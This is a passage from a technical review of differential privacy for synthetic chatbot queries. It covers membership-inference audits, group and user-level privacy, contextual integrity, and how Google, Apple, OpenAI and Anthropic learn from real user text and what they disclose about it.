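| ε = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Most of the signal remains under the fairer test without DP, so that leak is real, but almost none remains with DP. The hindsight figures also rise slightly as the privacy budget gets stricter, although more noise should reduce any real leakage. The classifier could be missing some leakage, since it learns from only a few dozen positive examples. It reached 0.64 on financial news at ε = 4, which may be a real leak or chance, given the 48 settings tested.

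The privacy guarantee rules out some of the reported leakage. At ε = 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 5%, an attacker can find at most about 8% of the records if the two datasets differ by one added record. In this experiment the target replaces another record, which raises the limit to about 14%. Sun and colleagues report 16% for financial news, which is above that limit. They found eight records out of about 50, where guessing would find two or three. The classifier found 7.2% in the same setting.

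Differential privacy also limits the AUC. Based on ε alone, the limit for an added record is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.62 at ε = 0.5. When one record replaces another, the limit is 0.73. Full privacy accounting would give lower limits. If DP fine-tuning behaves roughly like a single release with Gaussian noise and δ is about 10⁻⁷, they are 0.53 for an added record and 0.56 for a replaced one. The average AUC at this budget is 0.60, which is above both of these lower limits. The choice of score is the simpler explanation, though an error in the DP code could also explain this.

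### Are unusual records less well protected?

The researchers repeated the attack on randomly chosen records to compare unusual records with ordinary ones. At ε = 4, the AUC was 0.02 to 0.06 higher for unusual records than for random ones in all six comparisons that used the fine-tuned generator. Without DP, unusual records were clearly easier to detect among the legal documents but slightly harder to detect in the other two collections compared.

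However, the random group combines three separate draws, while there was only one group of unusual records, so chance affects the random group's result less. If chance raises the best AUC by 0.05 to 0.12 for one group, it would raise it by only about 0.03 to 0.07 for three combined. That alone would produce a gap of 0.02 to 0.05. The paper's error margins don't show whether chance explains the gap, because they mostly cover the random choice of absent records for comparison, not how results would vary across new releases.

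A second test pooled the unusual and random records and compared them with the same absent records. Without DP, on the legal documents, the attacker found 50% of the unusual records and 12% of the random ones at a false-positive rate of 5%. The test included only one DP setting, posts about drug side effects at ε = 4, which the researchers chose because it had already shown a gap. There the attacker found 7% of the unusual records and 3% of the random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The AUC was 0.127 higher for unusual records, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.24.

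This second result is the best evidence for the claim, but it could occur without any leak. Unusual records may tend to get higher scores whether or not they were in the data, in which case they would outrank a mixed group of absent records. Comparing unusual records that were in the data with unusual records that were not would avoid this problem.

Sun and colleagues also report that, under DP, a tenth of the records accounts for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage, compared with 10% if it were spread evenly, but noise alone would give about the same figure. If none of 32 records leaked anything and their measured leakage were normally distributed around zero, the top three would still account for about 40% of the total on average, because the paper's formula counts only positive values. Noise would also explain why Sun and colleagues could not predict which records would be in the top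 tenth from length, oddness or other features, and why those records changed from one setting to the next.

The experiments show that unusual records can be far more exposed than ordinary ones in synthetic text made without DP. They do not establish that unusual records also leak more with DP, although a small difference at ε = 4 remains possible.

### Matches that are coincidences

A company that finds a real user's phone number in its release may assume that the generator leaked it. But a generator that has learned the usual format and area codes will sometimes produce a real number by accident. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, call such matches phantom disclosures and describe a way to estimate how many there are:

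1. Split the users at random into a training group and a held-out group.
2. Make the synthetic text from the training group only.
3. List rare details from both groups, such as an email address that belongs to one user.
4. Compare how often details from each group appear in the release.

Suppose the training group has 90,000 users and the held-out group has 10,000. If the release contains the phone numbers of three held-out users, coincidence probably explains about 27 matches in the training group, and only matches beyond that number are evidence of a leak.

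In one experiment on a finance dataset, 271 of 763 matches with personal data were coincidental, so a simple count would have overstated the leakage. The same comparison works for longer passages and for whole texts with similar meanings, and it gives a lower bound on ε.

The audit needs no canaries, no access to the generator and no extra training, and it works on text made with or without DP. But only someone with the real data can run it. An outsider who finds a phone number in the release cannot tell whether it was copied from a real query or generated by chance.

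### Models trained on the synthetic text

Many outsiders will see only a chatbot trained on the release, not the release itself or the generator. If the release satisfies DP, the guarantee covers the chatbot too. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the release does not satisfy DP.

The researchers started with 5,000 artificial medical records and added 100 canary patients, each taking a medicine with an invented name. Each canary appeared between 1 and 64 times. One language model rewrote every record without differential privacy, and the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the rewritten text. They then measured how well the second model predicted the invented medicine, either from the rest of the record or in answer to a question about the patient.

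The rewriting instructions made a large difference. One version asked the rewriting model to paraphrase each record and preserve every medical fact, so the invented name could be copied into the new text. The other asked it to replace any rare or distinctive detail with a plausible fictional one. When GPT-5.5 followed the second version, the trained model showed little sign of having learned the medicines, even those with 64 copies. Software that automatically removed names, addresses and phone numbers helped little, because it did not treat an invented medicine as private.

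DP training on the real records at ε = 8 also protected them at 64 copies, but the resulting model predicted new records less well than most of the alternatives. Zhao and colleagues therefore see careful rewriting as a promising compromise. Rewriting has no formal guarantee, though, and it works only to the extent that the rewriting model detects what is distinctive. It can also introduce errors. In the paper's example, the rewritten record describes a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay as taking imatinib, a cancer drug.

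The study did not test DP synthetic text, so it does not show whether rewriting protects privacy better or worse than the methods that Yu and colleagues and others use.

### What this means for chatbot queries

Meeus and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all worked with text other than chatbot queries. Yu and colleagues used chatbot queries in their small audit, but they tested the synthetic text only by searching for exact copies of the planted secrets. Such a search would miss the faint traces that an attack model can detect.

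Some features of their data should make such traces weaker than in the experiments on emails and reviews. After deduplication, a typical query appears only once among 180,000. But the traces could also be stronger, because training went over the queries about ten times and the generator wrote a million synthetic queries, ten times as many texts as Mitchell and colleagues used.

DP limits the AUC of any attack, even by someone who has the generator itself. If the fine-tuning behaves roughly like a single release with Gaussian noise, the AUC can be at most about 0.79 for ε = 5.98 and 0.67 for ε = 2.91. The results without DP suggest that an attacker who has only the synthetic text would stay well below these limits, but this needs to be measured.

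A company could measure leakage before publishing any synthetic text. It would add a few thousand canaries to the real queries, each beginning like an ordinary request and ending with an invented detail, and hold out a similar set for comparison. It would then train an attack model on the synthetic text, which took Mitchell and colleagues four hours on 32 of Google's AI chips. The company should choose its attack using one set of canaries and report the result on another, because using the same set for both could overstate the leakage. It should also plant some canaries only once, because most private details appear only once in real queries.

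## Which sensitive content does the guarantee leave unprotected?

Differential privacy leaves some private content exposed even when the mathematics and the code are correct. Its protection weakens when a secret appears in several units of data. It gives no protection when outsiders can infer a secret from what a whole group typed, or when real text influences the release through a step that the privacy accounting leaves out.

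### One user with many queries

Yu and colleagues protect each query separately. Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten questions about their divorce. To hide all of them, the release would have to look much the same with ten queries missing. Removing the queries one at a time and applying the definition of DP at each step gives the group privacy formula. If M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP for single queries, and D and D′ differ in k queries, then

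Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ten queries at ε = 2.91 each, the limit is ε = 29.1, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about four trillion. With δ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the formula's last term exceeds 1 for six or more queries, so the formula no longer limits the change.

Part of this pessimism comes from using a single (ε, δ) pair. Gaussian DP gives a tighter limit, with μ growing in proportion to the number of queries. The table shows the maximum rate at which an attacker could detect that a user's queries were in the data, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It treats the whole procedure as one release with Gaussian noise, which is only roughly true.

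| Queries from one user | Total ε, at 2.91 each | Highest detection rate | Total ε, at 5.98 each | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.91 | 4% | 5.98 | 12% |
| 2 | 5.82 | 14% | 11.96 | 50% |
| 3 | 8.73 | 31% | 17.94 | 88% |
| 5 | 14.55 | 77% | 29.9 | Practically 100% |
| 10 | 29.1 | Practically 100% | 59.8 | Practically 100% |

Users who contribute more records get weaker protection, which *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) calls an undesirable outcome. People who confide in a chatbot every day therefore have the weakest guarantee.

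However, the total applies only to what the ten queries have in common. If the user names their lawyer in only one query, the name still has the protection of a single query. Removing near-copies before training, as Yu and colleagues did, also removes most verbatim repetition, but it leaves facts that are repeated in different words.

The remedy is user-level privacy, which protects everything one user typed. Ponomareva and colleagues prefer it in most cases and think that protecting single records has limited meaning in real applications. It requires either more noise or less data. For example, when Yu and colleagues count votes to match the mix of subjects, a user with ten queries can add ten votes to the same cluster. Hiding all ten votes as well as one would be hidden requires noise of 100 instead of 10, and the average cluster has only 180 votes.

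A company can instead cap the number of queries it keeps from each user. With a cap of one, the existing method gives user-level privacy without extra noise, but the company discards most of what its active users typed. A higher cap keeps more data but requires more noise. Ponomareva and colleagues mention the median number of records per user as a starting point for the cap.

Another method samples users rather than queries at each training step, combines the gradients from each user's queries and clips each user's total. It often gives better results than a cap alone, especially when users differ greatly and ε is small. But the well-known software libraries for DP training don't include it, and the company has to keep track of user IDs throughout training.

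Even a user-level guarantee may cover only a limited period. If a company publishes a new release every month at ε = 2.91 per user, the total ε for someone who uses the chatbot all year can reach 34.9. Ponomareva and colleagues describe this case and consider it an open question whether the real risk adds up the same way.

### Secrets that several people hold

User-level privacy does little to protect a secret that many users share. Suppose forty employees paste the same confidential plan into a chatbot and ask for a summary. Removing any one of them leaves 39 copies. At ε = 2.91 per user, the ε for all forty together is about 116, which is too large to give meaningful protection. If the generator writes about the plan at all, forty votes will stand out from noise of 10, and the selection step will treat the plan like any other popular subject, even though it is confidential.

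*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known critique of this kind. In one of its examples, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob later mentions it to Charlie. Removing everything Alice wrote still leaves Bob's message to Charlie. Making each person's entire conversations the unit of protection, including the replies they received, doesn't help either, because Alice took no part in Bob's conversation with Charlie.

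Users sometimes disclose other people's secrets. Brown and colleagues found an Enron email in which an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. A chatbot user who asks how to support a suicidal friend also exposes the friend. User-level privacy protects the friend as strongly as the user if only one user writes about the friend. If five users do, the guarantee for that secret weakens, because its ε is five times as large.

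A fact can remain secret even when many people know it, so the number of people who know it does not by itself justify weaker protection. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, the leaked files on shell companies that more than 300 journalists discussed in secret for over a year before publication.

Brown and colleagues draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flows only in ways that suit its setting. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Changing any of these can break people's expectations. For example, a crisis counsellor may tell the emergency services that a caller is in danger, but may not tell most other people. Crisis Text Line, a helpline, shared its conversations to help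 a for-profit company train language models for customer service, and Brown and colleagues regard sharing any such data as a privacy violation.

By this standard, a small ε isn't enough to decide whether a company may use a conversation. Giving contractors synthetic queries to annotate removes one objectionable flow of information, because they don't receive the user's words. But the purpose of using the conversation still changes from answering the user's question to improving a product. Brown and colleagues conclude that language models should train only on text that its writers intended for the public. They also allow further training on a person's own data when only that person uses the resulting model. Applied strictly, their conclusion would stop companies from learning from user queries at all.

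Ideally, DP would use the secret as the privacy unit, so that removing every mention of Alice's divorce from the data would barely change the release. A program would then have to identify where each secret begins and ends, a judgement that DP was designed to avoid. In 2022, Brown and colleagues judged that existing software couldn't do this. Current language models can easily infer a divorce from a question about custody, but they still can't determine from a pasted document whether its owner has already published it.

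Defenders of DP can point out that much of what people type is not shared. Brown and colleagues themselves say that user-level privacy suits a personal search history, and they agree that training with DP is better for users than training without it. Small groups also keep some of the guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a family whose members separately discuss one relative's illness. With five relatives and ε = 1 per user, the family's combined ε is 5.

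The remedies depend on how the secret spreads:

- If people paste identical text, removing duplicates before training leaves one copy, which then has roughly the protection of a single query. Paraphrases get through.
- If a group chat or email thread has several participants, the program can count it against every participant's cap. It keeps the text only if all of them have room for it.
- If a secret belongs to an organisation, the organisation can be the privacy unit. But Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that DP fine-tuning needs at least tens of thousands of units, and few companies have that many business customers. Leaving business accounts out is simpler.

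An audit can test the remaining risk. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest planting canaries several times as often as the cap on one user's records allows, to imitate a secret that a small group shares.

### Facts about groups

Some harmful inferences don't depend on any one person's queries. Suppose a factory manager believes about 5% of the workers want to join a union. A release then shows that many queries mentioning the factory are about how to organise one, and the manager raises the estimate to 30%. The higher estimate affects every worker, including those who have never used a chatbot.

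DP does not prevent this inference. It limits how much one worker's own queries can add to the manager's suspicion of that worker, so the manager would have reached almost the same estimate without them. The worker can't avoid the inference by staying away from the chatbot, and neither a smaller ε nor user-level privacy stops it as long as enough colleagues ask the same question.

Defenders reply that learning about groups is the reason to publish anything. A release that revealed nothing about factory workers would be useless for answering their questions, and a ban on such inferences would rule out most of medicine and social science. This is a good reason not to expect DP to solve the problem, but some facts about groups can still cause harm, as the manager's estimate could if it led to dismissals.

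The company therefore has to decide what to publish as well as how much noise to add. It can remove employers' names before training, or release the syntheticQueries only to annotators under contract. Staff can also check the queries for damaging generalisations and delete them. If the factory is a business customer, using the organisation as the privacy unit would also hide facts about the factory, but units that large require more data.

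### Steps outside the accounting

A company may state a correct ε for one training run while real text reaches the release in other ways.

The fine-tuning guarantee doesn't cover text the generator saw in pretraining. If a company's base model had already trained on its users' chats, the generator could reproduce the same queries even though the ε for fine-tuning was correct. Yu and colleagues chose a generator older than the queries, so it could not have trained on them, and they suggest applying DP to pretraining as well.

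Pretraining only on web pages does not keep all sensitive content out of the training data. Brown and colleagues note that the web contains leaked emails, posts that their writers later deleted, and addresses that others published out of malice. A release adds little harm if it repeats web text that any public model could already reproduce, but this reasoning does not apply to chats that only the company had.

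The overlap can also build up over time. Suppose a company trains a model on January's synthetic queries and then fine-tunes the same model on February's real ones. The privacy losses add up for anyone who typed queries in both months, even if no query appears twice, so a search for duplicates would miss the problem. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend recording which real data went into every synthetic dataset and model, down to the user IDs, and checking these records before each new run. The list of IDs can itself be sensitive, because if the dataset comes from medical records, the list identifies patients.

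Private evolution and private prediction both depend on prompts that somebody writes. If an engineer reads fifty real queries and then asks the model for "questions from nurses about a recall of insulin pumps", the prompt carries information from those queries, and the privacy accounting doesn't include it. The engineer can avoid this by writing prompts from public knowledge or from topics and counts released under DP, which could come from a small release made only for this purpose.

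Tuning a generator on real queries adds to the privacy loss. Yu and colleagues considered 144 combinations of batch size, learning rate, clipping length, training length and weight decay, but tried only some of them. Publishing twenty generators at ε = 5.94 each would bring the total ε to about 119. The real loss is far smaller because outsiders see only the chosen settings and the final generator. Tuning on public queries avoids the added loss entirely. Published quality scores can also leak a little, because researchers compute them from real queries without noise.

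Attaching each original answer to the most similar synthetic query would undo the protection, because it puts real text back into the release. A company might do this to save money, since it already has answers to all the real queries. Yu and colleagues discarded the original answers. The guarantee also doesn't cover a model that writes new answers, so that model should not have been trained on the same chats without DP. If the company needs the original answers, it can treat each query and its answer as one unit and train the generator on both, though answers are harder to protect.

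### The raw logs

Synthetic queries protect the real ones only from people who see the release. The originals remain on the company's servers, where a thief, a court or a careless employee can still reach them, regardless of the release's ε. Brown and colleagues mention email archives that became public through leaks and subpoenas.

Defenders can answer that with DP, the real text is at least kept in fewer places. Annotators and model trainers no longer need copies, so the company can concentrate on guarding one store. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend isolating that store, letting only reviewed programs run on it, removing human access wherever possible, and automatically deleting intermediate files as soon as they are no longer needed.

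Deleting the queries themselves is harder, because fine-tuning needs the whole dataset at once and a company that expects to train a better generator next year has a reason to keep them. With private evolution, the company can count a query's votes when the query arrives and then delete it.

Adding noise on each user's device would remove the need to trust the company. But the noise would average out less well. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that a company would need roughly n² users to match the quality it gets from n users when it adds the noise centrally. For example, it would need a million users instead of 1,000. They consider this impractical at present for user-level privacy. The two-server method of Bao and colleagues is a compromise between the two approaches.

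### What DP covers that removing personal details does not

Software that removes personal details finds a phone number in the usual format, but it can miss one spelled out in words or an email address written as "first initial, last name, at gmail dot com". DP protects queries containing these details too, because its protection doesn't depend on what a query contains.

One advantage of removing sensitive content over using DP is that repetition doesn't weaken the protection. A filter that recognises a phone number can delete it whether it appears in one query or a thousand.

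| What the queries contain | Removing personal details | DP per query | DP per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone number, in one query | Usually removed | Protected | Protected |
| A phone number in words, in one query | Often missed | Protected | Protected |
| A job, town and illness that identify the writer, in one query | Often left in | Protected | Protected |
| A phone number in 30 queries by one user | Usually removed | No useful guarantee | Protected |
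| A confidential plan in queries by 40 users | Usually left in | No useful guarantee | No useful guarantee |
| What a town's residents worry about | Left in | Not protected | Not protected |

"Protected" here means up to the stated ε, so how much protection that is depends on the budget.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend removing personal information before applying DP. Removal has little downside and gives some protection if the DP code is wrong. They advise replacing each name with a random but plausible one, since placeholders can make the synthetic text worse.

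### Do budgets of 6 or more mean anything?

Ponomareva and colleagues class any ε up to 10 as reasonable. They also call a guarantee at ε = 10 "formally almost vacuous", but add that it may still give substantial privacy in practice.

Sceptics can object that this gives up DP's main advantage, a proof that holds against all attacks. If the proven limit allows nearly any leak and the company relies on known attacks failing, then DP, like other methods, is supported only by its record so far. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that actual leakage is often below the proven limit, but they question whether DP should be the automatic choice when its formal guarantee fits language so poorly.

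A large ε also leaves little margin for error. The usual accounting assumes that every query enters each batch independently at random, but most software shuffles the data and works through it in order. According to research that Ponomareva and colleagues cite, the true ε can then be up to four times the stated one. A stated ε of 1 could therefore mean a true ε as high as 4, which is still a reasonable guarantee, but a stated ε of 6 could mean one as high as 24.

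The two researchers SYNTHIA interviewed argue that ε is the wrong measure. Guidelines from bodies such as the European Medicines Agency address the risk that someone will identify a person or infer a fact about them. The standard conversions from ε overstate that risk, which makes budgets of 5 to 10 look meaningless when they are not. Their example, with a maximum risk of 26%, concerns plain Gaussian noise in one specific setting, so it does not show that every ε of 6 is safe. But the argument is sound, and the limit of about 12% for a single query at ε = 5.98 suggests that it applies to chatbot queries too.

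The proof also assumes an attacker far stronger than most real ones. Ponomareva and colleagues add that very low privacy budgets are currently impractical for large models that generate text.

However, research that Ponomareva and colleagues cite found that measured leakage can differ greatly between training runs with the same ε and δ, depending on the batch size, the learning rate and the number of steps. A company therefore can't assume that an ε of 6 is harmless in its own training run because it was harmless in someone else's.

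An ε of about 6 can give real protection to a single query, as its defenders argue. It gives much less to a person who typed several related queries, since three queries at ε = 5.98 already raise the limit on detection from 12% to 88%. The practical argument for a large ε is weaker for chatbot queries than for text in general, because Yu and colleagues could halve ε while losing at most 2.2 points of win rate.

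## How do companies learn from real queries in practice?

Google and Apple both use synthetic text together with differential privacy (DP) in their software. Yu and colleagues proposed giving annotators DP synthetic queries in place of real ones, but neither company describes doing this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have people read some real chatbot conversations.

### Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, suggests the next word and corrects mistakes. Google trains Gboard's small language models on what people type, using federated learning. Each phone computes a training update from its user's text, and a server combines the updates without collecting the text. Google developed this method in 2017 and added formal DP guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). Xu and Zhang (2025) report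 in *Synthetic and federated* that every production Gboard model trained on user data had a DP guarantee by July 2025.

The synthetic text comes from large models trained on public data. Google prompts them, for example, to turn an article into a chat between people on their phones, without using anyone's typing. Keyboard models pretrained on this text had 22.8% higher relative accuracy in next-word prediction than models pretrained on ordinary web text. Further training on real typing with DP left only a slight advantage. Xu and Zhang still consider this private training critical before a model is launched.

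Google uses user data to weight the synthetic text that trains Gboard's proofreading feature. Its Gemini model adds typical mistakes to synthetic sentences to make pairs of faulty and correct sentences. Google gives more weight to the pairs that best match how people type on phones. It bases the weights on scores from small keyboard models trained with DP and a handful of results from live tests in the app, as described in *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025).

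The DP training protects everything one user typed, but Xu and Zhang don't report ε. They also don't mention using DP for the live test results, although a few averages over many users reveal little about any one user.

### Apple's emails

Apple uses DP to learn about the prompts people type into Genmoji, a tool that draws custom emoji. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (April 2025) explains that Apple polls randomly chosen devices to learn whether a particular prompt fragment has been used on them. Only devices whose users have agreed to share analytics take part, and these devices sometimes send a random answer instead of the true one. Apple says it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

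A simplified version shows why the number is so high. Suppose 100,000 devices answer truthfully half of the time and otherwise answer yes or no at random. Each answer then satisfies DP with ε ≈ 1.1. If nobody has typed the word "dinosaur", about 25,000 devices will still answer yes, with a standard deviation of 137. A hundred people who typed it would add about 50 more, which is too few to distinguish from the noise, but a thousand would add about 500.

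This works for short prompts but not for whole emails, so Apple uses synthetic messages to improve its email summaries:

1. A language model writes many messages on varied topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, without access to any user's email.
2. Apple computes an embedding of each message and sends the embeddings to a small number of participating devices.
3. Each device compares them with a few of its user's recent emails and picks the closest.
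4. Apple uses DP to learn which messages the devices picked most often, but not what any one device picked.
5. The most popular messages become training or test data, or Apple writes variations of them, such as an invitation to play soccer, for another round.

This closely resembles private evolution, with the votes cast on users' devices. The emails never leave the device, so Apple doesn't need to store them, whereas a company using ordinary private evolution would.

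In April 2025, Apple was using the method in beta software and planned to extend it soon. It did not state ε, the privacy unit, or how it limits the total privacy loss when one device answers many times. In the simplified example, 30 answers from one device could bring the total ε to 33.

### Research without an announced product

Google has described much more research on DP synthetic text than use of it in products. For instance, Bie and Syed tested private prediction on public datasets that stood in for sensitive data, and they named no product. They think the synthetic text could be useful in large companies, where one team could apply DP and other teams could work with the text without understanding DP.

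Microsoft researchers helped develop both DP fine-tuning for synthetic text and private evolution for text. Yue and colleagues also tested their fine-tuning method on private customer data. But Microsoft does not seem to have announced a product that relies on DP synthetic text.

### People who read real chats

In September 2026, Cox reported in 404 Media that OpenAI contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, sometimes reading whole conversations. The ratings are meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and stop it from presenting itself as human. The contractors also check for condescension and overuse of emojis, and reportedly earn more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

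The reviewers don't see usernames, but they see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Tech Times UK says these summaries contain past prompts, hobbies, background details and possibly a location. A summary combines clues from many conversations, which makes the person easier to identify even without a name.

OpenAI says it first removes personal information using a model called Privacy Filter. *Introducing OpenAI Privacy Filter* reports that the public version finds 98% of the personal details in a standard benchmark and misses about 20 in every 1,000. Results on other text can be much worse. On one specialised task, its F1 score was 54% before further training and 96% afterwards. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version, which may do better.

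The public filter looks for eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords, but not employers or illnesses. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and can miss details, especially in short texts.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI pointed to a help page only after the story was published, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). On its current help page, *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*, OpenAI says that authorised staff and service providers may access chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out. An older version, *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, has the same wording. So OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but where few users are likely to look. Someone who works with the prompts told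 Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but it excludes business accounts by default, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account.

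Under European law, a company may still have to tell users that contractors will see their chats, even if it removes names first. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone. The case concerned an EU agency, and its application to OpenAI is Constantin's interpretation, not a court's.

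Anthropic also uses human review for users who have switched on the relevant setting, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes using synthetic prompts in some training and suggests they may help with privacy, but it does not mention DP. None of the three companies seems to have announced that its reviewers work from DP synthetic queries instead of real ones.

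Synthetic queries would only partly replace this kind of review. Yu and colleagues generated only the first message of a conversation, whereas OpenAI's reviewers judge replies that may depend on earlier messages and the user's memory summary.

### Publishing summaries instead

A company that only wants to know what people use its chatbot for doesn't need synthetic queries. It can group similar conversations and publish a short description of each group. Anthropic does this with Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Clio*. Anthropic has since applied it to more than four million conversations to study which work tasks people use Claude for. Clio works roughly as follows:

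1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other personal details.
2. A program groups the summaries by meaning.
3. It drops groups with few conversations or few users.
4. A language model describes what the conversations in each remaining group have in common.
5. A language model grades each description for privacy, from 1 if it contains direct identifiers to 5 if it contains only general details.

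*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on attacking Clio, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group too small to keep.

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, which Tamkin and colleagues consider difficult to apply because the descriptions are rich text. The protection depends on how well the language models follow their instructions, so the company must recheck this whenever it changes models.

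A minimum group size without noise also has the weakness that Götz and colleagues described for search logs, since an attacker with many accounts can bring a group to one short of the minimum. This would be harder than with search queries, because the attacker can't be sure how the program will group the conversations.

### CanaryBench

Descriptions of groups can also expose people more directly, by quoting them. Mehta (2026) tested this in *CanaryBench* with 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. About 60% of the conversations contained a canary, such as an invented email address or phone number. A program grouped the conversations and described each group by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 groups that contained canaries, 50 had canaries in their descriptions.

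That result is almost inevitable when most conversations contain a canary and the descriptions quote them. Clio's descriptions are not meant to quote users, so the result is weak evidence of how much Clio leaks.

Mehta then published only groups with at least 25 conversations and removed text matching the patterns of common identifiers. No canaries leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. Removing the text probably prevented most of the leaks. The remaining groups still held 1,699 of the original 1,835 canaries, and if the grouping was the same in both runs, at least 30 of these 32 groups had leaked before. The program's patterns also matched the form of the canaries, but they would not match a secret that a real user describes in their own words.

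### Urania

Google researchers have built a system of this kind with a DP guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *URANIA*:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and a program turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A DP clustering program finds the centres of groups of similar conversations, and each conversation joins its nearest centre.
3. The program adds noise to the size of each group and skips those that appear too small.
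4. For a sample of conversations in each group, a language model picks up to five keywords each from a fixed list of about 200.
5. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords.
6. A language model writes a description of the group from these keywords alone.

The keyword list comes either from public conversations or from the private ones using DP. The last language model is never given a conversation, so it can't repeat a phone number from one, even if someone makes it ignore its instructions. Its descriptions have the same guarantee as the keywords, because post-processing doesn't weaken DP.

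The privacy unit is one conversation. The total ε is the sum of the budgets for the clustering, the group sizes, the keyword counts, and the keyword list if it is private.

The proof does not appear to account for a new conversation pushing another out of the sample, which can happen when a group is larger than the sample. Up to ten keyword counts can then change, but the noise is set for five. In the worst case, this would raise the total from 5 to 6 in the strictest setting tested.

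Clio's code is not public, so the researchers compared Urania with Simple-Clio, their own simplified version of Clio, on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The table gives results for a private keyword list. Topic coverage is the share of Simple-Clio's topics that Urania also found. For the last column, Gemini chose the better description of a conversation.

| Total ε | Groups | Topic coverage | Urania preferred |
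|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | Not given | 91% | Not given |
| 17 | About 3,700 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | About 3,300 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | Not given | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | About 300 | 8% | 64% |

At ε = 5, Urania missed more than 90% of the topics. Liu, Cohen and colleagues attribute much of this to the DP clustering program, which finds fewer usable cluster centres as ε decreases, and suggest that better clustering might help.

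Gemini's preference for Urania is poor evidence of quality, because it did not weaken when nearly all the topics disappeared. When Gemini scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. Simple-Clio's description is about Russian language support, and Urania's is about AI applications and open-source technology. The researchers acknowledge that people might notice such failures more readily than a language model does.

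Leakage was also tested in 200 runs on 100 artificial conversations. In half of the runs, one of the conversations was a sensitive one about health. The attacker tried to detect it by looking for a description close to it in meaning. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for Simple-Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error is about 0.04, so the difference could be chance.

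Even a clear difference would not show that Urania protects better than Clio, because Simple-Clio lacks Clio's minimum group sizes and privacy grading. The test also ran at ε = 21, where the proof guarantees almost no privacy, so any protection it measured would have come mainly from building the descriptions out of general keywords.

### What a company should disclose

Google's announcement of Urania, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025), makes the privacy guarantee sound much stronger than it is. It describes ε as a limit on the influence of "any single user's contributions", although the proof covers only one conversation. It also presents the leakage test as clear evidence of significantly stronger protection, without mentioning that the test used ε = 21 and 100 artificial conversations.

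The table compares what the companies' accounts disclose. For Urania, it includes the research paper.

| | Gboard | Apple's synthetic emails | Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Typing suggestions and proofreading | Email summaries | Describing chatbot use |
| Real data | Typing on phones | Recent emails on devices | Public chatbot conversations |
| In use | Yes | In beta software in April 2025 | No use announced |
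| Privacy unit | One user | Not stated | One conversation |
| ε | Not stated | Not stated | 5 to 17 for quality, 21 for leakage |
| Where the original text is processed | On the phone | On the device | On the company's systems |

A regulator would need more than these entries to judge a claim of DP:

- **The total budget:** ε and δ should cover every release and every repeated query to a device over a stated period, and the company should say how it defines neighbouring datasets. It should also publish the noise level, sampling rate and number of steps, because a single ε can greatly overstate the risk.
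- **What lies outside the guarantee:** This includes pretraining on the same users' data, settings tuned on real queries, and measurements such as Gboard's live tests.
- **Access to the originals:** The company should say who can read the real text, for what purpose and for how long. A correct ε for a synthetic dataset is compatible with contractors reading the same conversations in another project.
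- **Evidence that the software works as described:** Nobody can tell from synthetic text whether the program added the right amount of noise. A regulator would need to inspect the code or commission an audit, and any published leakage test should state its ε, its sample size and whether the data were real.

Most users can't make much use of an ε value. Apple tells people who share analytics that it may use "privacy-preserving techniques" to learn about aggregated trends. That description is easy to understand but too vague to compare with another company's promise.

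A company using Yu and colleagues' method at ε = 5.98 could instead tell users that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of detection is at most about 12% for one query and 88% for three related ones. It would also have to say that it keeps the original queries and whether anyone reads them.
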